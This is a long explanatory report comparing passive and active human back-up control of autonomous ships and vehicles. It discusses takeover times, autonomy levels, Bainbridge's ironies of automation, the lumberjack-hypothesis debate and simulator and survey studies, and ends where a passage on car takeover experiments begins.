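# Passive and active back-up control of autonomous ships and vehicles

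## What do passive and active back-up control mean?

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions without human action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such vessels Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS). The first commercial contract to build one was for the container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which the Norwegian companies Yara and Kongsberg announced in 2017. Most designs keep a person, the operator, in reserve, either on the bridge or in an onshore control centre from which people monitor or steer ships. The operator takes over when the automation fails or cannot handle a situation. Many cars with automated driving functions rely on their drivers in the same way.

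Back-up control can be passive or active. A passive back-up does nothing until an alarm sounds or the automation visibly fails. An active back-up follows the operation throughout, keeps some of the tasks and can step in before any alarm.

### One crossing, played twice

Suppose a small uncrewed cargo ship is making a half-hour fjord crossing in the evening. Software steers the ship, and an operator ashore serves as back-up. Twelve minutes out, a motorboat leaves a marina and heads across the ship's path. The software slows the ship, but the motorboat then turns back towards the ship, and the software can no longer find a course that keeps the required distance. An alarm sounds in the control centre.

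A passive back-up operator gets involved at this point, having spent the crossing on paperwork, as the arrangement allows. The operator now has to find out where the ship is, what the motorboat has been doing and why the ship has already slowed down. The operator needs this information before choosing whether to stop or turn, and the motorboat is getting closer in the meantime.

An active back-up would have checked the route and traffic before departure and kept radio watch during the crossing. This operator saw the motorboat leave the marina, called it, got no answer and stopped the ship two minutes before the alarm was due.

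Four features separate the two roles. They also separate both from a technical fallback, in which a machine backs up a machine.

| | Passive back-up | Active back-up | Technical fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trouble | The operator waits and may do other work | The operator follows the operation | No person takes part |
| Who decides on intervention | The automation sets the moment, through an alarm or a visible failure | The operator, with or without an alarm | Software, by preset rules |
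| What the person knows at that moment | Little more than the alarm and the displays show | How the situation developed | Nothing, and safety does not depend on it |
| Tasks that stay human | The takeover itself | Some continuing work, such as route checks or radio, and the takeover | None during the fallback |

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a proposal for certifying autonomous ships step by step, describes a technical fallback that uses two processors. The main one runs sophisticated software that also saves fuel, and a simpler one checks its output. If the main processor stops sending data at the required rate, or sends potentially dangerous orders to the rudder and engines, the simpler processor cuts the main one's power, takes control and steers for the nearest safe point. The control station receives a message, but the manoeuvre goes ahead even if nobody ashore reads it.

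### Takeover and the time it needs

Passive and active back-up control are both forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine handles continuous control. In passive back-up control, the person does very little monitoring. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, distinguish this supervisory loop from the control loop, in which the operator directly operates the ship. Takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to the person, including the time the transfer takes.

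Much of that time goes into situation awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) uses the standard definition of this as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. An operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing and why is "out of the loop".

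Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, turn takeover into a comparison of two times. The maximum response time, TMR, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act. The response deadline, TDL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The operator can safely turn to other things only while

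TDL > TMR.

"Passive and active back-up control of autonomous ships and vehicles" gives rough TMR values of 20 minutes for a crew that has to get out of bed and one minute for someone awake but busy with another task. At ten knots, a ship travels more than three nautical miles in 20 minutes and about 300 metres in one minute.

The inequality helps only if the automation can calculate TDL. If it can, it can also sound an alarm early enough, a state Rødseth and colleagues call "autonomous control". If the automation can keep the ship safe for a while but cannot calculate for how long, the ship is in an "operator assisted" state, and the operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away from the controls. A passive back-up therefore makes sense only in the autonomous state. In the assisted state, someone has to keep assessing the traffic and weather, which is already much of what an active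 back-up does.

Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, go further and recommend that the operator wait for a warning instead of continuously monitoring one ship "where most of the time nothing happens", because people lose situation awareness that way. They would limit the automation to conditions in which it can reliably give enough warning, and free the operator for other work in the meantime. They think an operator ashore would very likely need less than a minute to take over. They base this opinion partly on experiments with car drivers, which pointed to about seven seconds, and say that nobody can yet give an exact figure for ships.

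Their case depends on the automation detecting its own limits. Cheng and colleagues separate failures that the autonomous system detects, for which it can raise an alarm, from failures that it does not detect. When a failure goes undetected, the operator has to watch the situation as it unfolds and notice that something is wrong. A passive back-up cannot do this until the failure is obvious. An example would be the evening on the fjord when the software classified the motorboat as a buoy and no alarm sounded.

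Zhang and colleagues list three ways the decision to take over can go wrong: the operator fails to take over when necessary, takes over at the wrong time, or takes over without need. Active back-up carries a risk of the third error, because an operator who can step in early has more chances to interrupt automation that is working well.

### Design domain and operational envelope

An automated function's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. The term comes from SAE International, the engineering society whose vocabulary the car industry uses. It describes only the automation, so it poorly suits a ship designed to leave part of the work to people.

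Ship researchers have therefore added a wider term, the operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which the ship and all its functions can be operated safely. Fjortoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, trace the term back to the design domain and present it as a way to describe how operators and automation cooperate. Suppose the fjord ship's software can cross open water but cannot berth, so the operator berths the ship by remote control. Berthing is then outside the software's design domain but inside the ship's envelope. Rødseth and Wennersberg stress that such a handover is part of the system's design, and they keep the word "fallback" for the predefined state that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope.

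### Levels of autonomy for ships

Regulators and researchers usually describe autonomous ships by level. The IMO has four degrees:

1. Seafarers are on board, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship remotely, with seafarers on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship remotely, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship is fully autonomous.

The IMO used these degrees to examine how its existing conventions apply to such ships, which led to its non-mandatory MASS Code. The degrees specify where the people are, but not what they do during the voyage. Zhang and colleagues expect people ashore to keep supporting control and monitoring even at the fourth degree.

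Ørnulf Jan Rødseth drew up a finer scale in 2017 for the Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships. Veitch, Kaland and Alsos used it when they designed a control centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (*Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, 2021).

| Level | Label | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct control | The bridge crew steer without decision support |
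| 2 | Decision support | Software advises and the crew decide |
| 3 | Automatic bridge | The crew continuously supervise automated operation |
| 4 | Periodically unmanned | Staff ashore supervise continuously and muster the crew if necessary |
| 5 | Remote control | Staff ashore monitor and directly control an uncrewed ship |
| 6 | Automatic | Staff ashore monitor an uncrewed ship under automatic control |
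| 7 | Constrained autonomous | Staff ashore continuously supervise an uncrewed, partly autonomous ship |
| 8 | Fully autonomous | Nobody is on board and nobody supervises |

You can't tell from the level alone whether a ship's operator is a passive or an active back-up. Veitch and colleagues assumed Level 7 for their centre, and "continuous supervision" at that level sounds like active back-up. Yet they also write that in current operating models the centre has mostly a back-up role. When the software fails to solve a navigation problem, the ship goes into a fail-safe state until operators step in, solve the problem and hand control back. A passive back-up would be enough for that.

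A ship's level of automation can also change during a voyage. Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a bridge that is empty at night in good weather and fully crewed in port. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine's *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022) likewise allows a craft to reach different levels depending on the context. Different functions can also be at different levels at the same time. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that fire protection may have to run without human help for the whole voyage, while navigation does so only where the anti-collision system can give enough warning. One operator could then be a passive back-up for the fire system and an active back-up for navigation, and could change roles during the voyage.

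Rødseth and Wennersberg would drop the levels because, in their view, a process is either autonomous under given conditions or it is not. For example, an ordinary autopilot is autonomous when there are no obstacles ahead for a sufficient time, because the operator can trust it. Among obstacles, it needs constant human judgement and is merely automatic. If a radar is added that warns the operator early enough, the autopilot is autonomous again until the warning comes. The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, but the need for a person to watch it changes. For the study of back-up control, knowing whether a person has to watch is more useful than knowing a number on a scale.

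### Levels 2, 3 and 4 for cars

SAE International's scale for road vehicles is more explicit about who the fallback is. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is the fallback and must supervise constantly and correct the car without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, the car does the whole driving task within its design domain. The driver is still the fallback and must respond when the car issues a request to intervene, but may otherwise stop watching the road. At Level 4, the system is its own fallback within its design domain and must bring the vehicle to a safe condition even if nobody responds. Remote staff may help a stranded vehicle afterwards.

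Level 3 is passive back-up almost by definition, and Level 4 replaces the human back-up with a technical one. Level 2 is harder to place because the driver has the duties of an active back-up, including intervening before any request, but has handed over most of the tasks that would keep a person busy. Assigning people this duty in the rules does not mean they can carry it out for long.

### What other authors mean by the words

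Neither "passive back-up" nor "active back-up" has a settled meaning, and some authors use the same words for quite different things. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes control centres whose modes range "from passive monitoring to active remote control". Under that distinction, an operator who is not controlling the ship would count as passive, even if they were alert and following its every move. Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?*, use "passive monitor" for an operator who has become bored and out of the loop during long, uneventful stretches of open water, and who may well have started the shift as an active back-up.

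The review by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the distinction between passive and active back-up control, but its labels can mislead. It describes two roles for an operator supervising a ship remotely. The "backup" operator evaluates incoming navigational information and decides whether to take over, while the "passive-control" operator stays on standby until the system explicitly requests intervention. In this report's terms, the "passive-control" operator is a passive back-up, and the "backup" operator is closer to an active one, although the review gives that operator no continuing tasks beyond assessing the situation.

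Zhang and colleagues end that passage by citing Cheng (2023), *A novel system-theoretic approach for human-system collaboration safety*. The abstract of Cheng's paper contrasts remote control with remote supervision but does not use "backup" or "passive-control" as role names, so those labels are best credited to Zhang and colleagues.

### What the 2022 review found

In *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems*, Veitch and Alsos (2022) examined 42 studies of how people supervise and control autonomous ships. They asked how such systems currently adopt human control, which methods and theories researchers use to address safety and design problems, and which research gaps, regulatory obstacles and technical shortcomings are the main barriers.

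They found that operators have an active role in keeping autonomous ships safe, "above and beyond a backup role". They also found that two methods dominate risk assessment: System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find unsafe control actions and interactions as well as broken parts, and Bayesian networks, which link causes to effects with probabilities. They concluded that operators ashore will need new skills and training. A later survey, *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, similarly describes seafarers becoming "remote supervisors and collaborative partners".

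An "active role" in this sense is broader than active back-up. Veitch and colleagues had already listed planning before the voyage and assessment after it among the operator's tasks, along with monitoring and intervention. An operator could do all the planning and still be a passive back-up during the crossing, waiting for an alarm.

A systematic review is good evidence of what a field has studied, which methods it uses and where its researchers agree. It cannot show that ships with active back-ups have fewer accidents than ships with passive ones unless the underlying studies compared the two, and in 2022 there was little operating experience to compare. A year earlier, Veitch and colleagues had found only a handful of onshore control centres, none with a proven way of operating. Because the operator's job did not exist yet, they inferred what operators would need from workshops and from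 visits to remote air-traffic controllers and an autonomous bus. Lynch and colleagues knew of no autonomous-ship accident they could study, so they analysed a drone accident instead. Veitch and Alsos's finding is best read as a well-supported account of the role that researchers expect operators to have. Experiments would be needed to show whether an operator in that role takes over faster or better than one who has been waiting.

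## Why would a person who only waits become worse at taking over?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out most of the reasons to expect a waiting operator to do worse, before there were autonomous ships. The paper is about process plants, where operators in a control room look after continuous industrial processes. Its main irony is that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more may depend on the person its designers hoped to do without.

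### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". On the fjord crossing described earlier, the software handles the open water and predictable traffic, leaving the operator to deal with the motorboat that turns back. The operator therefore loses the easy cases that people practise on.

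Physical skills fade with disuse, particularly the sense of how much to correct and when. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot, corrected and overshot again. An expert who has long been watching automation may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an odd response could mean a fault or a misjudged correction. Ships respond slowly to their rudders, so the same trouble seems likely at sea.

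Knowledge fades too, because people recall more easily what they use often. Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises won't replace that. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An onshore control centre staffed with former captains would likewise depend on skills from past practice.

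A person who only waits also stops paying attention. Citing N. H. Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concludes that alarms have to detect rare faults. Somebody must then notice when the alarm system itself fails, and the operator is poorly placed to do so. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

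When an operator is called to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the situation demands unusual actions. The operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but waiting has provided little practice and little information. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

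Some operators seem to have objected to the arrangement. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed to stop them.

Her paper reports no experiment of its own, and she limits the argument in two ways that matter for ships. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. And if a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, she would have it do so automatically. Her example of a system that cannot is an aircraft in flight. A ship is in between, since it can often stop, but stopping may be dangerous depending on where it is.

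### How reliability removes practice

Suppose that a ship needs human help once in 200 hours and that one operator looks after six ships. The 200 hours are invented. The six ships come from MUNIN, an early research project on uncrewed ships, which envisaged that number for the open ocean, according to Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*. An eight-hour shift covers 48 ship-hours, so the operator gets a call about once every

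200 / (6 × 8) ≈ 4.2 shifts.

If engineers make the automation ten times as reliable, the interval between calls becomes 2,000 / 48, or about 42 shifts. For an operator who works 20 shifts a month, the chance of a month without any call rises from under 1% to about 62%, assuming calls arrive at random. If one call in ten involves a possible collision, the operator now meets such a case about once in 417 shifts, or roughly two years of full-time work.

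The company could restore the old number of calls by giving the operator 60 ships. The operator would then know much less about each ship, and two ships would be more likely to need help at the same time.

More reliable automation can still make the ship safer, even if operators become worse at taking over. In 10,000 hours of sailing, the old version needs help 50 times and the new version five times. If operators mishandle 5% of the old version's calls for help, 2.5 go wrong. If operators with less practice mishandle 20% of the new version's calls, one goes wrong. They would have to mishandle half of the new version's calls to cancel out the improvement. A person can therefore accept Bainbridge's whole argument and still prefer the more reliable ship. But it would be a mistake to calculate that ship's safety by assuming that the operator will rescue the same share of cases as before.

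### Four mechanisms

It helps to separate four mechanisms by which waiting makes a person worse at taking over, because they develop over different periods and a remedy for one may not help with another. Researchers often group the problems of waiting together. For example, *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) groups complacency, loss of skill, too little mental work, sudden mental overload and loss of situation awareness as "out-of-the-loop problems".

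**Vigilance loss** sets in within a single watch. The expected result is that someone monitoring a quiet display will miss signs of trouble or notice them late, and that a break will help. It should hardly affect a passive back-up, who is not watching. An active back-up whose only remaining task is to look at screens is the most exposed, which is why Rødseth and Wennersberg preferred operators to wait for a warning. The size of the effect on ships is uncertain. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, monitoring time affected participants' boredom but had only minor effects on performance. For partly automated cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

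**Skill loss** builds up over a longer period without practice. An operator who has lost skill is likely to handle the controls clumsily even with plenty of time and a perfect understanding of the situation. Simulator sessions or regular turns at the controls should slow the loss. An active back-up who follows every crossing but never steers would still lose steering skill, because they get no more steering practice than a passive one, though they probably keep a better eye for traffic.

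**Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity** means not knowing what has happened on the current voyage. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gave them time to form predictions and provisional decisions, which are more useful in a crisis than a list of readings. An operator who responds to an alarm has not had that time, and must either act on minimal information or spend time catching up. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows on the displays until the fault is beyond control. Unfamiliarity should slow a veteran as well as a novice, and simulator training can't prevent it because it doesn't teach the operator about the current voyage. An active back-up avoids much of the problem by following the operation.

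**Misplaced trust** grows with a record of good performance. Operators should therefore do worst at the first failure after a long good run, and experiments have found that people often miss a first failure but detect later ones more reliably. Bainbridge adds that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, even a conscientious operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Too little trust can also make performance worse. She cites an experiment by A. R. Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

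Vigilance loss and misplaced trust can look alike from outside. On the evening when the ship's software classified the motorboat as a buoy, an inattentive operator would not have seen the boat on the camera, while an operator who trusted the software too much would have seen it and assumed that the software was dealing with it. In both cases, an active back-up can become a passive one without anybody deciding on the change. Lu and colleagues allow for this by classifying driving according to what drivers are doing rather than what they should be doing. Two people using the same automation are therefore in different states if only one of them watches the road throughout.

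### A five-minute time budget

The mechanisms matter most when time is short. Suppose two ships are two nautical miles apart and closing at 24 knots, so they will meet in 2/24 of an hour, or 300 seconds. At that distance, an alarm sounds and the automation has no safe manoeuvre of its own. The times below are illustrative.

| | Operator who has been waiting | Operator who already has the picture |
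|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 30 s | 30 s |
| Rebuilding the picture | 150 s | 0 s |
| Deciding | 30 s | 30 s |
| Turning the ship | 90 s | 90 s |
| Time left | 0 s | 150 s |

The waiting operator finishes the turn just as time runs out. The other operator has two and a half minutes to spare, or one nautical mile at that closing speed, and could use some of that time to call the other ship or check the decision. In the notation of Rødseth and colleagues, TDL is 210 seconds because the turn has to begin within that time. The waiting operator's TMR is also 210 seconds, so the condition TDL > TMR is not met.

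Unfamiliarity accounts for the 150 seconds in this example. The other mechanisms could make the takeover even slower or less effective. An operator whose attention has drifted may take longer to notice a problem that raises no alarm, one who trusts the software may hesitate to overrule it, and one who is out of practice may turn the ship badly.

An earlier alarm would also solve the problem. If it sounded at three nautical miles, the waiting operator would have 450 seconds and the same margin as the better-informed operator had at two. More warning time can make up for poorer situation awareness, provided the software can detect the danger a mile further out. That may be difficult if the danger is a boat that has not yet turned.

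How long operators need to take over is unsettled. Porathe asks whether the answer is "six seconds or six minutes" and says it depends on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop the operator is. A watch officer who has followed events may need only seconds, while someone ashore who has been busy with another ship is more likely to need minutes. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) cite first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers will last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

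### What ship captains report

Merchant ships already have a kind of passive back-up. The captain, or master, may be asleep or doing paperwork while a junior officer runs the bridge, and comes when the officer calls. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used this as a stand-in for taking over from an autonomous ship in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). They asked 47 masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

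The average was 2.9 minutes (174 seconds) in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The emergency figure is close to the 180 seconds that the example above allows for noticing the alarm and understanding the situation again. The similarity is encouraging, but the two situations differ. An operator already at a control desk would not have to walk to the bridge, but a captain gets a briefing from an officer who has been following events.

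That briefing seems to help a lot. Of the 37 masters who assessed the officer's handover in their most stressful call, 27 found it effective and only one found it ineffective. By comparison, 18 masters found the bridge's alarms and messages effective and 11 found them ineffective. An operator taking over from software would have to start with alarms and messages of this kind.

The masters also estimated how much time the situation had allowed. On average, they needed 3.2 of the 10.3 minutes available in their most recent emergency call, and 3.1 of 8.1 in the most stressful one. That left several minutes for deciding and manoeuvring, more than in the hypothetical collision case. But TMR is a maximum, so averages are a poor guide to safety here. Nine masters estimated their emergency response time at five minutes, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles, and the longest estimates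 were ten minutes.

The most stressful calls were most often about collision avoidance. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that officers had often called too late, just as software can raise its alarm too late.

Response times showed practically no correlation with experience (−0.007). This fits the unfamiliarity explanation, because even an experienced captain has to find out what happened on the bridge in the last ten minutes. The evidence is weak, because a small, self-selected group estimated the times from memory in an online questionnaire.

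The survey shows that people with regular practice can respond to emergency calls even when those calls are rare. Thirty-eight of the masters had received such calls, and they recalled an average of only about 11 in their careers, yet they got to the bridge and took charge. Masters have usually stood watches for years before they get a command, and they go on handling ships between emergencies. An operator ashore may not have that regular practice.

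### The lumberjack hypothesis

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve performance while everything works and worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack hypothesis, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published online in 2013. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that each experiment had to compare different degrees of automation ("DOA") on the same task.

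The researchers counted automation as higher in degree if it did more of a given stage of the work or reached a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which range from −1 to +1.

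| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All three results were in the predicted direction and statistically significant. The trade-off looked strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in that group, but only two of the six experiments measured such performance, so the figure is suggestive at best. The researchers' explanation is that people who still choose the actions have to keep understanding the situation, which would favour an active back-up who still makes some decisions.

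The meta-analysis has two larger weaknesses. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks, and only three of the experiments used experts. Ranking also discards the size of an effect, so a statistically significant delay of one second counts as much as a delay of a minute. The results therefore support the direction of the trade-off in the laboratory, but a shipping company cannot use them to estimate how much slower its operators will be.

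### A test with nuclear crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews used a computerised system to carry out procedures, either manually or at one of three higher degrees of automation. During the scenarios, a pressure relief valve failed to close and the crews had to respond. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the hypothesis. The expected effects on workload and on performance during the failure did not appear.

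Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted since at least 2018 that data from simple tasks could predict performance in complex work. They hold that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. After the simulator experiment, they advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack hypothesis to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns failures of the automation itself, in this case the procedure system, but the valve was part of the plant. A working support system would be expected to help crews manage a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions. The awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a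 valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and they pointed out that the operators had reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much greater statistical power, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. That largely answers the objection about sample size. They have since explained that the procedure system could not move to its next step while the valve was stuck, so the crews did face automation that had stopped. The objection that they did not measure routine performance is harder to answer.

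The argument about the valve is useful for ships because two kinds of trouble can lead to a takeover. In the first, the software works properly but cannot find a safe course, and it alerts the operator. This resembles the nuclear experiment, whose results give some reason to think a capable crew can cope. In the second, the software misreads the traffic and carries on. This is much closer to the failures in the lumberjack hypothesis, and the nuclear results give little reason to think a crew would cope with it.

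The simulator crews were also far from passive. In the first part of each scenario they tested the relief system for about half an hour, so they could see the valve fail before the main disturbance began. Laboratory experiments, too, typically present several failures in one session. Neither side of the dispute has tested an operator who has waited 42 shifts for a call.

### Which form of the claim survives

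The evidence does not establish that every increase in automation makes people worse at handling its failures. Laboratory results vary, and the best-known test with professional crews, by Jamieson and Skraaning, did not find this pattern. Their results do not establish that experts are immune to the effect, either.

The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, that an operator who has not followed a voyage needs time to understand it and, without that time, will do worse than one who has followed it. The captains' estimates suggest that catching up can take minutes, even for very experienced people. With a long enough warning, the disadvantage could disappear. Skill loss may add to the disadvantage, but the evidence here does not show how quickly operators of autonomous ships would lose their skills or how much training would preserve them.

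This narrower claim supports active back-up only if the operator can stay attentive. An operator told to watch an uneventful screen for eight hours would lose vigilance, and might know little more at takeover than a passive back-up who had spent the shift on paperwork.

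## What have simulator experiments measured?

Simulators let researchers stage the same emergency many times and change the conditions between runs. Erik Veitch, Ole Andreas Alsos, Tingting Cheng, Kristine Senderud and Ingrid Bouwer Utne did this with operators of autonomous vessels, varying five factors among 32 participants (*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 2024).

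| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better |
| Passive monitoring before the emergency | 5 or 30 minutes | Longer monitoring increased boredom but had only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

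Each participant faced two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take control unprompted.

### Two boats and a ferry

Cheng and colleagues examine the emergencies more closely in their analysis of human errors. Their data seem to come from the same experiment, because the 32 gamers and navigators, the monitoring times, the numbers of vessels and the time limits all match. However, they describe the fifth factor differently, as whether the automation sent a warning.

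The simulated vessel was a copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry shuttles across at three knots under automatic control. When a boat comes within 40 metres, the ferry stops to let it pass, but this leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat. The software can't deal with two boats at once, so the participant has to press a button for manual control and steer clear with a joystick. The researchers set how much time the participant had by choosing where the second boat started. At five knots, that boat covers about 51 metres in 20 seconds and 154 metres in 60 seconds.

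Cheng and colleagues timed the takeover from the moment the second boat left its berth until the participant pressed the button. They also measured how close both boats were at that moment and how close they came afterwards. They took the combined length of the ferry and the other boat, about 15 metres, as the minimum safe distance. In interviews, they asked participants whether they had noticed the danger in advance and whether they had followed a plan.

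In ten sessions, the boat hit the ferry before the participant took control, and in three more it did so afterwards. If these counts cover both emergencies for all 32 participants, about one emergency in five ended in a collision. The time available had the largest effect on takeover performance, followed by task complexity and then the warning. Participants supervising three ferries in heavy traffic had an estimated 31% chance of failing to take over, according to the researchers' statistical model.

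That percentage is a rough estimate. Three factors significantly affected takeover time, and each had two conditions, making eight combinations. Sixty-four emergencies would average eight per combination, so one more collision in a combination would raise its estimated risk by 12.5 percentage points. Traffic also increased with the number of ferries. Participants with one ferry watched fewer than ten boats, while those with three watched 15, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra ferries from that of a busier canal.

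More people pass with a longer time limit partly because someone who needs 30 seconds to take over will fail a 20-second test but pass a 60-second one. The 20-second limit was also strict, since the inland-vessel experiments that Christensen and colleagues cite suggest that takeovers take longer.

The comparison between gamers and navigators suggests that gamers can learn to steer a small, slow ferry with a joystick. Eleven of the 16 navigators held a certificate with no limit on the size of ship, but their experience may have been of little use for this task. The comparison is weak evidence about who should supervise a cargo ship, which takes much longer to stop and has to follow more complicated traffic rules.

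### Can half an hour stand for months?

Participants performed almost as well after 30 minutes of monitoring as after five. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of boredom by itself, but it did matter in combination with the time available. A plausible explanation is that bored operators start a few seconds late, which matters with 20 seconds available but hardly at all with 60. With so few participants, though, the combined effect could also be a coincidence.

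Cheng and colleagues chose the two periods because psychological studies suggested that people stay vigilant for five minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. The longer period therefore ended at about the time when participants were expected to lose vigilance. The researchers also told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure that they could see and hear the request to take over. They therefore did not measure failures to monitor the screens or missed alarms, the errors that boredom seems most likely to cause.

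A thirty-minute session is a reasonable test of vigilance early in a watch, but it can't show how much skill an operator loses over a winter with few calls, or how much trust builds up after hundreds of safe crossings. The operator in the earlier example, who gets one call in 42 eight-hour shifts, waits 336 hours on shift between calls, which is 672 times as long as the experiment's longer condition.

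The design also lacked a true passive back-up. All participants were watching before the emergency, and none was doing paperwork or had continuing work such as radio watch or route checks. The experiment therefore does not test whether someone who has followed a voyage takes over better than someone who has not, but it gives some reason to doubt that half an hour of dull watching is enough to ruin a takeover.

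### Six ships and 54 coloured flags

Nearly a decade earlier, the European Union's MUNIN project tested a prototype control centre for uncrewed cargo ships. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes two days of trials with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. Each operator monitored six ships, each with a dashboard of nine panels. Every panel showed a green, yellow or red flag, so the operator had 54 flags to watch. A yellow flag called for attention and a red one for immediate action.

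The mariners worked through five scenarios: two engine faults, a storm, a ship that broke the collision rules, and a difficult approach to an anchorage where a crew would take over. They took turns as operator and captain, and a member of the project team played the supervisor.

One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Another participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Even when operators noticed an alarm, they had trouble telling how urgent it was or how fast the situation was getting worse, because a coloured flag shows only the current state. They also lacked information they would have had on a bridge without looking for it, such as the movement of the waves and the sound of the engines. They asked for cameras and sound from the ship so they could check what the displays were showing.

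The captain lost track of even more, and Man and colleagues describe the captain as the weakest link in the team's awareness. Under the centre's rules, the captain made the final decision but joined only when the operator asked for help through the supervisor, and no rule specified when the operator had to ask. The captain was in effect a passive back-up to the operator. During an engine fault, the operator soon saw that the problem needed an engineer. In the collision scenario, however, the operator expected to manage alone and called the captain late. The captain then had to learn about the situation from the operator and the shared screens with little time left.

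Five people are enough to find problems like these. If an operator misses a silent alarm once, the designers know that it can happen and can add a sound, but they do not know how often it would happen. If we count one missed alarm in five scenarios and treat the scenarios as independent trials of the same task, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which is too wide to be useful. The scenarios also differed, the same mariners appeared in several of them, and some of the software was unfinished. Man and colleagues therefore use the trials to draw design lessons. They advise against copying a ship's bridge ashore, and want alarms that come earlier and show where a situation is heading.

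### How a car takeover experiment works

Researchers have tested far more car drivers than ship operators. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. The car then sounds an alert at a set time before it would reach an obstacle, and the researchers record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and brakes or steers. A comparison group may drive the same route by hand.

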